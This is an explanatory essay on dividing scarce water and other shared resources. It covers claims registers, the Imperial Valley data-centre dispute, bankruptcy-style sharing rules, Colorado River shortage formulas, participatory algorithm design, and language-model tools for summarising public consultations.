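Some claims can't be recorded as an amount. About 22 miles east of Seattle, a power plant diverts part of the Snoqualmie River into vertical pipes that drive turbines underground. Ziaja (2022), in *How Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making Is Influencing Environmental Law and Climate Adaptation*, reports that the plant can supply about 35,000 homes. The rest of the river drops 268 feet over a granite cliff, and the mist that rises from the falls is sacred to the Snoqualmie Indian Tribe. The more water the plant diverts, the less mist there is. The river is also a breeding ground for Chinook salmon, a federally protected fish that Puget Sound's dwindling orcas eat.

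In 2008 a federal appeals court upheld the plant's licence against the tribe's claim of religious freedom. Anyone modelling such a river still has to decide how to represent the mist. The usual choices are to give it a price, protect it with a constraint, or leave it out of the calculation and let the parties negotiate.

A price lets the program compare everything in dollars. Suppose a unit of water earns $100 as electricity and a survey values the same unit at $60 as mist. A program that maximises total value sends all the water to the turbines. If the survey value were $110, it would send all the water over the falls. With fixed prices and no other conditions, the program won't divide the water, so a small error in the survey can switch all of it from one use to the other. A price that falls as the flow increases would allow a division, but someone would have to estimate the price at every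 level of flow. The survey is also doubtful. What people say they would pay depends on how much money they have, and a tribal member may refuse to name any sum as compensation for losing the mist. Analysts sometimes discard such refusals as invalid answers, which removes the strongest claims from the data.

A constraint could require the program to send at least 20 units of water over the falls. This protects the mist from being traded for electricity, but only up to that minimum, which someone has to choose. The requirement costs $2,000 in lost electricity. The plant's owner may well quote that figure as the price of the mist, but it only measures what the owner gave up.

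Negotiation allows the tribe to explain what matters about the mist, which may not be the average flow. If certain days or seasons matter most, the plant could generate more power at other times, and both sides would do better than under a uniform minimum. However, the water still has to be divided while they negotiate, so they need an interim rule. Whoever prefers that rule can stall without losing much. At an existing power plant this is usually the owner, because the plant is already operating.

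The three claims can be recorded in different ways. Electricity has a market, so a price suits it reasonably well. Salmon need water that is deep enough, cool enough and rich enough in oxygen, and biologists can estimate those thresholds for the model to use as constraints. The tribe is the only authority on what the mist is for, so the register should state its claim in its own words, and the modeller should add a number only after the tribe has agreed to it. That number needs a date and a way to revisit it, because warmer streams and smaller snowpacks are changing how much water there is to share, as Ziaja notes.

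### Claimants who arrive late or not at all

Even a complete register goes out of date when somebody new wants water. Suppose a data centre moves into the example basin and claims 10 units. If an engineer gives it a weight of 5, between the irrigators' 7 and the smallholders' 4, the program reallocates the smallholders' entire 10 units to the data centre without anyone having to decide that the smallholders should lose their water.

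A real case is under way in southern California, where the Imperial Irrigation District holds rights to 3.1 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons). The district holds these rights in trust, so individual landowners don't own them outright, according to TechSpot's *California's largest AI data center is suing for access* (2026). In April 2026 a developer asked the district for 880 acre-feet a year to cool a 330-megawatt data centre. The district refused on 1 May, and the developer sued in June. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing's *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief* gives only the developer's side, but it shows how much parties can dispute in each field of a register.

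Even the amount of water claimed is unclear. KPBS's *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit* (2026) puts it at 260 million gallons a year (about 798 acre-feet) but also reports that the project needs 750,000 gallons a day (840 acre-feet a year), and the petition is for 880 acre-feet.

The developer bases its claim on land. It controls a neighbouring 160-acre farm and offers to stop irrigating it, so that the data centre would add "no net new demand" on the river. But according to the petition's figures, the farm has used an average of 803.7 acre-feet a year, which leaves a gap of about 76 acre-feet. Most of this would apparently have to come from a 46-acre plot that has been out of service, so using that water would in practice add new demand. Runoff from the valley's fields feeds the Salton Sea, a shrinking lake, and water that evaporates in a cooling system won't reach it.

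The legal force is just as contested. The petition quotes a 2020 appeal decision, *Abatti v. Imperial Irrigation District*, which held that the district's customers have a "right to service" attached to their land. That is weaker than a right to a fixed volume, and the decision left the district free to adjust deliveries among its users. The district refused the application under a rule for small parcels, which bars new connections within 300 feet of a city's drinking-water supply. It referred the developer to the City of Imperial, but Western Water's *Data center water fight heads to Imperial County court* (2026) notes that the city was already suing to stop the project. Because the district relied on a connection rule, it did not decide whether a data centre should rank below a farm.

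The evidence conflicts as well. The developer had promised to use recycled wastewater and, according to the petition, had made arrangements with two cities that later backed out. One of them, El Centro, announced in December 2025 that it had made no agreement with any data-centre developer. The petition also reports that eight days after the refusal, the district's chair told voters that "we have not been asked for water thus far", which would have been hard to say if there had been a public register with dated entries.

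The field on trading may be the most important. Amir (2026), in *A 330 MW data center wanted to buy a farm*, argues that the precedent matters more than the volume, which is tiny beside the district's total. If a court lets one company move a farm's water to industry, other landowners may find that selling access to water pays better than growing crops. TechSpot points out that farmworkers, repair shops and equipment suppliers also depend on those crops. A list of water accounts would leave out these groups and the Salton Sea, but a register could give each a row, with the amount left blank until somebody has measured the loss.

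The district reserves up to 25,000 acre-feet a year for new projects outside farming, and 18,620 of that was still available, enough for 21 data centres of this size. But the developer says only two industrial projects have obtained water in sixteen years, so the reserve may be harder to draw on than these figures suggest. The long-term supply may also be less secure. CEQA Developments, a legal blog, reports an August 2026 appeal ruling on a geothermal and lithium project in the same county, in which the court found no substantial evidence that the district could supply the project for its expected 50 years.

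The data centre's water suit was still pending on 12 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026), which relays other outlets' reporting. By then the project had lost its county approval because a judge ruled that officials had wrongly shielded it from environmental review, according to Suzuki's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (2026). The developer said it would seek a new trial and was also considering other sites. The court also ruled against the county's emergency freeze on data centres, and Dodd's *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (2026) reports that it found too little evidence of an immediate threat. In September the irrigation district, which also supplies the valley's electricity, adopted rules that make data centres the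 first to lose power when it makes cuts, according to Suzuki's *Imperial Valley utility adopts new pricing rules* (2026).

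## Choosing a sharing rule

Even if everyone in the example basin accepted the register, the claims would still total 160 units and the river would supply only 100. Economists call this a claims problem, or a bankruptcy problem, because the creditors of a failed company are in the same position. O'Neill's *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982) began the formal study of such problems, and Thomson's *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (2014) surveys the large literature that followed. The basic model contains only the supply and the size of each claim. A sharing rule has to distribute the whole supply without giving anyone a negative amount or more than they claimed.

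### Six rules for the same 100 units

In the table, E is the supply, c is one claimant's claim and C is the total of all claims. The values of a and b are whatever numbers make the amounts add up to E. Here, a is 25 and b is 15.

| Rule | What a claimant receives | Town (claims 30) | Upstream irrigators (60) | Smallholders (40) | Wetland (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | c × E / C | 18.75 | 37.5 | 25 | 18.75 |
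| Equal awards | The smaller of c and a | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Equal losses | c − b, or nothing if that is negative | 15 | 45 | 25 | 15 |
| Talmud | If E is at most C/2, equal awards with every claim halved; otherwise c/2, plus equal losses on the other halves | 15 | 45 | 25 | 15 |
| Strict seniority | The smaller of c and whatever earlier claimants have left | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Random arrival | The average of strict seniority over every possible order | 18.3 | 38.3 | 25 | 18.3 |

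Thomson traces the proportional rule to Aristotle, and the constrained equal awards and constrained equal losses rules to the twelfth-century scholar Maimonides. Random arrival, one of O'Neill's rules, might suit a river where nobody can prove who came first.

The smallholders get 25 units under five of the six rules because their claim equals the average claim. The town and the wetland claim less than the average. Equal awards is the best rule for the wetland and the second best, after seniority, for the town. The irrigators claim the most and prefer seniority, then equal losses.

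The seniority row assumes that the irrigators come first, followed by the town, the smallholders and the wetland. Its allocation matches the one from the weights of 8, 7, 4 and 2 only because there is enough water for both the irrigators and the town. In a dry year with 50 units, the weights would give the town 30 and the irrigators 20, while seniority would give the irrigators all 50.

The Talmud rule comes from two old legal cases. In one, two people hold a cloth, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person concedes the half he doesn't claim, so they split the disputed half equally, leaving the first with three quarters and the second with one quarter. In the other case, a man dies owing his three widows 100, 200 and 300. If he left 100, each widow gets a third. If he left 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, and if he left 300, they get 50, 100 and 150. The first division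 looks equal and the last looks proportional, but the middle one looks like a mistake because it is neither.

Aumann and Maschler (1985) showed in *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud* that all three divisions follow from the principle of the cloth. When the estate is 200, for example, the first two widows receive 125 between them. The first claims only 100, so she concedes 25 to the second. They split the other 100 equally, so the first gets 50 and the second gets 75. The same check works for any pair of widows in any of the three estates.

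In the example basin, the Talmud rule gives the same shares as equal losses when 100 units are available, but in the 50-unit year it gives each claimant 12.5. Equal losses would give the irrigators 32.5, the smallholders 12.5, and the town and the wetland 2.5 each. The town's households use 12 units, so the town could supply them under the Talmud rule but not under equal losses.

### Properties that separate the rules

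Economists compare sharing rules by their general properties, because if people compare only this year's amounts, each claimant will back whichever rule gives it the most. Several of these properties matter to anyone who runs a canal.

An instruction to "share equally", for instance, is ambiguous. Sharing the 100 units of water equally gives everyone 25. Sharing the 60 units of shortage equally reduces each claim by 15, which leaves the irrigators with 45. The proportional and Talmud rules avoid this ambiguity because they produce the same amounts whether people divide the water or the shortage.

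River authorities also rarely know the season's supply in advance. Suppose the authority divides 50 units in spring, and another 50 arrive in June. Under the proportional, equal-awards and equal-losses rules, it can divide the second 50 among the unmet claims, and everyone ends up with the amount in the table. The Talmud rule, however, gives everyone 12.5 units in spring, and applying it again in June brings the irrigators' total to 31.25, nearly 14 units less than the 45 they would have received if the authority had forecast all 100.

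Awards can also depend on who counts as one claimant. Under equal awards, if the smallholders register as 40 families claiming one unit each, every family gets its full claim. The smallholders then receive 40 units instead of 25, and the other three claimants get 20 each. If the irrigators respond by registering as 60 farms claiming one unit each, the town and the wetland get less than one unit each. Equal losses rewards merging claims instead. If the town and the wetland's officer file a joint claim for 60, three claimants each lose 20 units, and the pair gets 40 instead of 30. O'Neill proved that, given a few standard conditions, the proportional rule is the only one under which claimants cannot change their combined award by splitting or merging.

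Some rules also guarantee each claimant a minimum. One modest minimum is the smaller of a claimant's claim and the total supply, divided by the number of claimants. For the wetland, this is 7.5 units in either year. The equal-losses rule gives the wetland less than that in the 50-unit year. The proportional rule meets the minimum in that year, but would give the wetland only 5.6 units in a disastrous year with a supply of 30.

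| Property | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same result from dividing the water or the shortage | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Same result if the water arrives in stages | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody gains by splitting up | Yes | No | Yes | If supply is at least half of all claims |
| Nobody gains by merging | Yes | Yes | No | If supply is at most half of all claims |
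| Guarantees the modest minimum | No | Yes | No | Yes |

All four rules in the table are also consistent, which means if one claimant takes its water and leaves, the others can apply the rule to what remains and get the same amounts as before. This lets a canal committee check its own part of a large allocation without everyone else's figures. Random arrival is not consistent. If the smallholders leave with their 25 units and the others recalculate, the town's share falls from 18.3 to 17.5.

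Strict seniority fails a more basic test, that equal claims should get equal awards. The town and the wetland each claim 30 units, but the town receives all 30 and the wetland receives none. An irrigator would reply that the claims aren't equal, since one is older. The basic model doesn't include the age of a claim, so people have to decide whether age should count before they choose a rule.

### What an inflated claim earns

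Suppose the irrigators need 60 units but report 90. Under the proportional rule, their award rises from 37.5 to about 47.4, and the other three claimants lose between 3 and 4 units each. Equal awards still gives them 25. Equal losses and the Talmud rule would both give them 45 for an honest claim, but the inflated claim raises their award to 67.5 under equal losses and only to 50 under the Talmud rule. Strict seniority would give them all 90 if nobody checked the claim against the court decree.

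If every claimant exaggerates by half, the proportional rule gives them the same amounts as when everyone was honest. But if only the wetland's officer stays honest, the wetland's share drops from 18.75 units to 13.3. Claimants may therefore exaggerate just to protect themselves.

Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, point out that almost all research on claims problems assumes the claims are already known. They cite a 2012 result by Ashlagi and colleagues for cases where people can claim any amount up to a common limit. If the rule uses the whole supply, treats equal claims equally and never gives a larger claim a smaller award, every stable outcome gives each claimant an equal share, or the limit if that is smaller. In the example basin, everybody would report 100 and receive 25. A builder whose web form accepts any number may therefore get equal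 division, whichever of these rules the program uses.

The usual remedy is to require evidence and punish false claims, but honest claimants then have to pay for evidence too. Under equal awards, the irrigators receive 25 units whether they claim 25 or 60. If proving a claim costs anything, they have no reason to document the other 35 units, and the register will show less than they need. Anyone who later uses it to plan a reservoir could then underestimate demand.

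Zumer and colleagues work out when claimants do best by claiming truthfully. The answer depends on the marginal gain, which is the extra award a claimant receives for one more unit of claim. Proving a true unit must cost no more than the smallest marginal gain the rule ever produces, or claimants will claim too little. Claiming a false unit must cost at least as much as the largest marginal gain, or they will claim too much. Under the proportional rule and equal awards, and under equal losses with three or more claimants, the smallest gain is 0 and the largest is 1. These rules can therefore guarantee honesty only if proof costs nothing and a false unit costs at least as much as a real unit is worth.

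A variant of the Talmud rule does better. It switches from equal awards to equal losses when the supply reaches 1/N of all claims, rather than half, where N is the number of claimants. With four claimants, each does best by claiming honestly as long as proving a true unit costs at most a quarter of its value and proving a false unit costs at least three quarters. Zumer and colleagues prove that no other reasonably smooth rule keeps claimants honest over a wider range of costs.

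In the example basin this variant gives the same amounts as equal losses. By claiming 30 false units, the irrigators would gain 22.5, so a penalty of three quarters of a unit for each false unit would cancel the gain. Without a penalty, they would gain more than twice as much by lying as under the proportional rule. The variant therefore suits only an agency that has meters and can impose fines. It also assumes that each claim has a true size that a court can discover, which is plausible for a crop but less so for a wetland.

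### Rules hidden in an objective function

A program can apply one of these rules even if nobody chose it by name. Das notes that designers of allocation algorithms usually maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, the welfare of the worst-off person, or the product of everyone's welfare, known as Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash.

If welfare is just the number of units received, maximising the sum again does not distinguish between the rules. Maximising the smallest amount gives everyone 25 units, and so does maximising the product of the amounts. That product is 390,625 for equal shares, about 329,600 for the proportional amounts, 253,125 for equal losses, and zero for strict seniority, because the wetland gets nothing.

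Programs usually maximise the sum of the logarithms of the amounts, which has the same solution as maximising their product. If a claimant has x units of water, a small extra amount raises the logarithm by about 1/x per unit. Moving a little water from a claimant with more to one with less therefore increases the sum, so the program stops only when everyone has the same amount. With 100 units and four claimants, each gets 25. In a wetter year, some claimants would reach their full claims, and the program would share the rest equally among the others, as the equal awards rule does.

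Multiplying each logarithm by the claim makes the program stop when c/x, the claim divided by the amount received, is the same for everyone. Each claimant then receives the same fraction of their claim, which is the proportional rule. The amounts must add up to 100, so that fraction is 100/160. The irrigators receive 12.5 units more than they did without the multiplication.

Penalties for shortage work in the same way. Minimising the squared losses in units, as in the first table for this basin, produces the equal-losses rule. If the engineer divides each squared loss by the claim, the program produces the proportional rule. If the engineer instead measures each loss as a share of the claim, which divides the squared loss by the square of the claim, the irrigators get only 29.1 units.

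### The price of fairness

The three welfare measures lead to different divisions when a unit of water is worth more to one claimant than to another. Suppose an orchard earns $300 from each unit of water and a bean grower earns $100. Each could use 10 units, but only 10 are available in total.

| What the program maximises | Water to the orchard and the beans | Income of each | Total income | Price of fairness |
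|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 10 and 0 | $3,000 and $0 | $3,000 | 0% |
| Product of the incomes | 5 and 5 | $1,500 and $500 | $2,000 | 33% |
| Lower of the two incomes | 2.5 and 7.5 | $750 and $750 | $1,500 | 50% |

The price of fairness is the fraction of the greatest possible total that people give up by applying a fairness criterion. In this example, each unit earns the orchard the same amount. If the last units did less good, as they often do on a farm, the price of fairness would be lower. A program that maximised the economic value of the example basin would need figures of this kind for all four claimants, including the wetland.

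The percentage lost also depends on which total it is measured against. In the earlier example of three farmers, one spare turn of water would raise Bruno's welfare by 35 points or Ana's by 10. Giving it to Ana loses 71% of the possible gain, but only 14% of the three families' combined welfare, which would be 160 instead of 185. Both figures are correct, though an opponent of helping the worst off would presumably quote the 71%.

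Das reports a study with two colleagues in which a rule of helping whoever would gain most often kept the total benefit closer to its maximum than a rule of helping the most vulnerable first. They suggest this may partly explain why people accept the first rule in short medical emergencies. Das also warns against assuming that the institution was aiming for the highest total in the first place.

In *Bankruptcy Allocation of the Colorado River Water*, Rightnar and Dinar compared a plan that maximises regional welfare with equal awards and with a rule of proportional deficits. They focused on how a smaller river would affect the region around the Salton Sea. The proportional rule produced less total welfare, but they judged it more robust and politically easier to adopt. A rule that people will accept may be worth some lost income, since they can spend years in court over one that would yield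 more.

### Repaying water that someone lends

The rules so far divide one supply once, but an irrigation authority divides water every month, and a farmer who needs none one month may need a lot the next. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) studies a pool to which each member contributes a fixed amount every round.

In their example, three members each put in one unit per round. The first two want 2 units each in each of three rounds. The third wants nothing until the last round, when it wants 6 units, so each member wants 6 in total. If the pool splits each round's supply equally among those who want some, the first two members get 1.5 units each in the first two rounds, and all three get 1 unit each in the last. The members' totals are 4, 4 and 1, and the third has lent two units and got nothing back.

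Credit fairness requires the pool to track what members lend and borrow, and to give net lenders priority when they want their resources back. Zahedi and Freeman designed a procedure, LendRecoup, that does this. A member gains one credit for each unit lent and loses one for each unit borrowed. In every round, each member has priority for as many units as its own contribution plus its credits. By the last round of the example, the first two members have −1 credit each and the third has 2, so their priority claims are 0, 0 and 3 units. The third member takes the whole pool, and each member finishes with a total of 3 units.

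Zahedi and Freeman prove that if a credit-fair pool also leaves no useful resource idle, every member gets at least as much as it would have had by keeping its own contribution. But the ledger gives members a reason to lie about their needs. No procedure that ignores members' identities can be credit fair, leave no useful resource idle and ensure that members never gain by lying. In their proof, a member who needs one unit in the first round claims to need none, lends the unit, and uses the credit to finish five rounds with 4.5 units instead of 4.

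LendRecoup prevents lies that would benefit the liar within the same round. That may be enough in a computing centre, where people can't easily predict when they will need more machines. But a farmer knows in March that the crop will need a lot of water in July, so lying in one round to gain in a later one would be easier on a canal.

Zahedi and Freeman tested LendRecoup on records of computing jobs from a Google cluster, with 50 simulated members over 500 rounds. No member did worse than it would have done alone. Under two rival methods that favour whoever has received least so far, about 36% of members did worse, though even the worst-off member kept about 96% of what it would have had alone. But those methods produced more equal totals. Adjusted for contributions, the worst-off member received about 40% as much as the best-off under one of them, compared with 26% under LendRecoup and 8%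 when the pool ignored past rounds.

The model is simpler than a real river. Its pool never shrinks and a unit is equally useful in every round, whereas water lent in July is of little use in November, and a drought may arrive when the lender wants the water back. Members also need something to contribute, and the wetland in the example basin has no legal share. It could not build up credit by taking less in a wet year unless somebody first gave it a starting share.

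### Rivers, and the claims that rules take as given

Actual river agreements tend to combine several rules. In the federal modelling for the Colorado in 2027 and 2028, Arizona absorbs 80% of the first 300,000 acre-feet of Lower Basin shortage and 43.33% of the next 1.2 million, according to Western Water's *Colorado River Plan sets framework for post-2026 cuts* (2026). In a shortage of 1.5 million acre-feet, Arizona would lose 760,000 (240,000 plus 520,000). The final plan cuts Arizona's water by the same amount, about 27% of the state's supply according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026). The Lower Basin states and Mexico are together entitled to 9 million acre-feet a year, so a purely proportional rule would reduce each one's entitlement by about 17% in the same shortage.

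After 2028, shortages would follow priority unless the states agree on another rule, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado River Operations After 2026*. Arizona's main canal has low priority, and Western Water reports that the modelling assigns the state 77.4% of the first 1.814 million acre-feet of shortage from 2029. On that assumption, Arizona would lose about 1.16 million acre-feet in the same shortage of 1.5 million acre-feet, another 400,000 a year from the change of rule alone.

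The government can't simply switch to equal percentages. RFD-TV's *The Colorado River After 2026* explains that treaties, court decisions, contracts and agreements between states have created a system of rights that isn't based on them. Not everyone would welcome the change, either. Nevada's governor called for a plan based on shared sacrifice, but the Colorado River Indian Tribes were glad that the plan protects priority rights, according to the livestock newspaper WLJ. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Shortage Allocation Model and Alternative Distribution Model Documentation* (2026) covers distributions by priority, by priority with no shortage for tribes, and pro rata, so negotiators could at least compare them. Bolster (2026) reports in *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts* that the four Upper Basin states face only voluntary measures. The formula doesn't apply to those states,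 and its percentages don't show whether leaving them out is fair.

Researchers have also adapted the rules for other rivers. *Weighted Bankruptcy Rules and Transboundary Water Resources Allocation* applies a weighted version to the Tigris. *A new bankruptcy method for conflict resolution in water resources allocation* (2014) uses the Euphrates to test a rule that counts both the water each country contributes and the water it claims, in line with a 1997 United Nations convention on shared rivers. Most of the Euphrates' water comes from Turkey, so counting contributions should favour Turkey over Syria and Iraq. Neither work reports that the countries adopted its rule.

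The most serious objection to all these rules is that they take the claims as given. The proportional rule cuts everyone by the same percentage, so a user who started with ten times as much water as a neighbour still has ten times as much, even if the original rights were unfair. It also ignores what the water is for, so a unit for the town's lawns counts as much as one that keeps the wetland alive.

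A guaranteed minimum partly addresses this objection. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) describes a family of rules that give each claimant the same minimum, or their full claim if that is smaller, and then divide the rest in proportion to the unmet claims. In the example basin, a minimum of 0 units produces purely proportional awards, and a minimum of 25 produces equal ones. A minimum of 12 would cover the town's households and give the four claimants 20.4, 34.3, 25 and 20.4 units.

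The register also makes it possible to set a different minimum for each claimant. Households need 12 units, the smallholders' food plots need 16 and the wetland needs 15, for a total of 43. Dividing the other 57 units in proportion to the remaining claims brings the totals to 20.8 units for the town, 29.2 for the irrigators, 27.7 for the smallholders and 22.3 for the wetland. This meets every essential need, but the irrigators receive about 8 units less than under the proportional rule.

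Claimants can gain from these minimums by appearing needy, so the evidence for those 43 units will need closer checking than the evidence for the rest. Somebody also has to decide that food plots and birds belong in the first group and the wages of the irrigators' workers don't, and the irrigators will want a say in that decision.

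## Designing with the people affected

The river authority could give the irrigators a say by inviting their board to a meeting, sending a survey to every farm, or letting all four claimants vote on the minimums and promising to use the result. It first has to decide who takes part, when they join, how much power they have over the outcome, and what happens when they disagree.

It is easy to overlook when the people affected join the design process. If they join after an engineer has fixed the objectives and the data, they can argue only about what is left. For *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025), researchers asked 126 residents of Longyearbyen, an Arctic town, to choose among energy systems that cost little more than the cheapest one. One resident objected: "Cannot choose desired energy solution". Designers should expect that complaint whenever they draw up the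 options before asking anybody.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to divide power over a program's design. An organisation can design the program alone, which takes few resources and may be enough when everyone agrees on the goal, such as the shortest drive. It can collect people's views and let its own designers decide what to do with them. Or it can put what people specify directly into the program, giving up some control to gain trust.

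### Models that vote on food deliveries

Lee and colleagues tried the most direct arrangement with surplus food. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, takes food that shops and school kitchens can't use before it expires, and volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Dispatchers choose each recipient by hand, often based on convenience, and sometimes handle more than 100 donations a day. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but it tends to direct food to wealthier areas, because donors are often there.

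Over a year, three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors helped design a program that recommends recipients for donations. Fifteen of the 23 completed every individual session. The researchers started with eight factors that people had called important in earlier interviews, including travel time, neighbourhood poverty and the number of weeks since a recipient's last donation.

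Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions, each describing two invented recipients and asking which should get the food. A program used the answers to fit a model of that person, with one number for each fact about a recipient. The model scores a recipient by multiplying each fact by its number and adding the results. Suppose somebody's numbers are 3 for poverty and −2 for travel time, with both facts on a scale from 0 to 1. A pantry in a very poor area (0.8) a long way off (0.9) scores 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6. A shelter in a better-off area (0.3) close by (0.1) scores slightly higher, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the model predicts that the person would pick the shelter. If the person had actually picked the pantry, the program would adjust the numbers, and it continues until the model matches the whole set of answers as closely as it can.

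Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. After comparing their rule with the fitted model, ten of the 15 chose the model. One manager kept his own rule because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case choices, even though his rule predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. A staff member noticed that the paired questions made her think about driving times, while writing a rule made her think about poverty and income. Whoever decides how to ask the questions therefore has some influence over the answers.

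For each donation, every person's model ranks all the possible recipients. A Borda count combines the rankings, as in Pitt and Mertzani's example, except that last place earns 0 points instead of 1. The participants also decided each group's share of the votes, giving an average of 46% to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The invented example below has only three possible recipients, and everyone within a group agrees.

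| Group and its votes | Nearby shelter | After-school club | Distant pantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 46 | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations, 24 | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers, 19 | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| Donors, 11 | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total points | 92 | 119 | 89 |

The club wins because nobody ranks it last, even though only the volunteers rank it first. If each group had 25 votes, the club and the pantry would tie on 125 points, so deciding how many votes each group gets is part of choosing the sharing rule. In the real system, a dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with an explanation for each, and makes the final choice.

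The researchers then ran the program on the records of 1,760 donations from 2018. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality, from 0 when every recipient gets the same amount to nearly 1 when one recipient gets everything.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of donations | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Donations to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
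| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The dispatchers had evidently left room to improve fairness and distance at the same time. But the test replayed old records, so no volunteer had to accept the new trips, and the team had not yet put the program into use. *WeBuildAI* also compares the program only with busy dispatchers, not with a program that an engineer designed alone from the same eight facts. Two of those facts count past donations, and almost any sensible use of them would spread the food more evenly. The gains may therefore come more from having a program at all than from the way people designed it.

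All the participants said that the organisation's openness to different groups made the program seem fairer, and eight came to view the organisation more favourably. One volunteer still thought the program was fair but trusted the organisation less after she saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access. She also wondered whether other people had put as much care into their models as she had. Seven participants wanted the screen to show each group's first choice, which often didn't make the top twelve. Several liked the Borda count, though three found it hard to think of an alternative, so their approval may not mean much.

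The people who eat the food took no part in the design. Lee and colleagues explain that the organisation had no contact details for them and that most didn't know how the food reached them, so staff from pantries and shelters spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who reported their education had at least a bachelor's degree.

Dividing a river would test this approach harder than allocating food did in Pittsburgh. Nearly all the Pittsburgh participants wanted food to go to poorer places, and most were choosing among other people. Lee and colleagues think participants would gain little by answering dishonestly, because each model affects so many unpredictable decisions. But in the example basin the same four claimants return every year, and the irrigators can work out exactly which weights would favour them.

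### Playing the basin before dividing it

Companion modelling deals with such conflicts by having water users build and play a simulation of their own basin. The method starts with a role-playing game. *Companion modeling, conflict resolution, and institution building* explains that playing the game lets people check whether its landscape, rules of behaviour and results resemble their own. Researchers then turn the game into a computer model in which simulated farmers follow the players' rules, so that everyone can try out other arrangements without waiting for another season.

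In the Lingmuteychu catchment in the highlands of Bhutan, villages had fought for generations over water for transplanting rice. By custom, the upstream village of Limbukha controlled the water and released it to the villages below on the tenth day of the fifth lunar month, which was late for the farmers there. *Learning to Share Water in the Highlands of Bhutan*, from the CGIAR Challenge Program on Water and Food, describes a game in which players from seven villages placed their crops on a board and bargained over irrigation water. The players then discussed the real catchment and agreed that Limbukha would release the water five days earlier.

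At first, Limbukha's farmers refused to act on the settlement. They accepted that everyone had agreed to it, but said a legal agreement should have been signed first. Around the end of 2005, the seven villages formed a watershed committee with members from each, the first of its kind in the country. A second model helped them set it up, according to *Companion Modeling, Conflict Resolution, and Institution Building*. The committee later protected springs, repaired an abandoned irrigation channel and built a pond in each village, and five more villages eventually joined the process.

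This is the programme's own account of its success, and it doesn't compare water flows or harvests before and after. Still, the villagers changed a date on a real canal, which few modelling projects can show. They also made the decision themselves, whereas the officials in Bali had planned to keep Lansing and Kremer's simulation in government offices. The delay over the signature suggests that a game can produce an agreement but that people upstream may want something firmer before they give up water.

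### Language models that sort opinions or stand in for people

A national inquiry can't gather everyone around a board, as seven villages can. The Independent Water Commission (2025) asked 73 questions about how England and Wales should regulate water and received 50,114 responses. Four campaigns supplied 48,345 of these, or about 96%, and only 1,605 came through the official website. For the open questions, the commission's staff used a government tool called Consult to find the main themes, while policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups.

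Consult first proposes a list of themes, which officials can edit. A language model then assigns each response to one or more of them. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that sorting the responses took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. It also reports that the tool agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours the tool because it had two chances to match. The F1 score is a fairer measure because it accounts for both missed and wrongly added themes, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The tool scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

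The tool probably sorts responses about as consistently as people do, but a count of themes can still obscure a small group's concerns. About 1% of the 1,650 people who described themselves on the official form, or some 17 people, were farmers or land managers. If all of them raised the same problem with irrigation, it would barely show in the count. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which checked the tool on a different consultation about disability benefits, left themes below 5% out of its comparison of rankings because they were unlikely to change the overall picture. This may be reasonable for a summary of public opinion, but one well-documented claim can matter a great deal in a claims register.

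AI summaries of public opinion have a similar weakness. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and tested 18 language models as summarisers. The models tended to under-represent minority positions. General-purpose models also could not reliably check the summaries, since the correlation between their ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4.

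A partial remedy is to link every summary to the original comments, as a tool called VoicesView does for council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle. But according to *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), the tool retrieves ten comments per issue, from a collection of 1,484 in Seattle, and excludes any shorter than 200 characters. The links let readers check the summary against those ten comments but don't show what the other speakers said.

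Other projects use language models to speak for people who aren't there. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a tool in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. The tool transcribed the discussion as it happened and generated remarks from the viewpoint of absent groups. Participants and facilitators found that it raised points they hadn't considered, though some remarks were too general. They also worried about relying on software to imagine other people's views.

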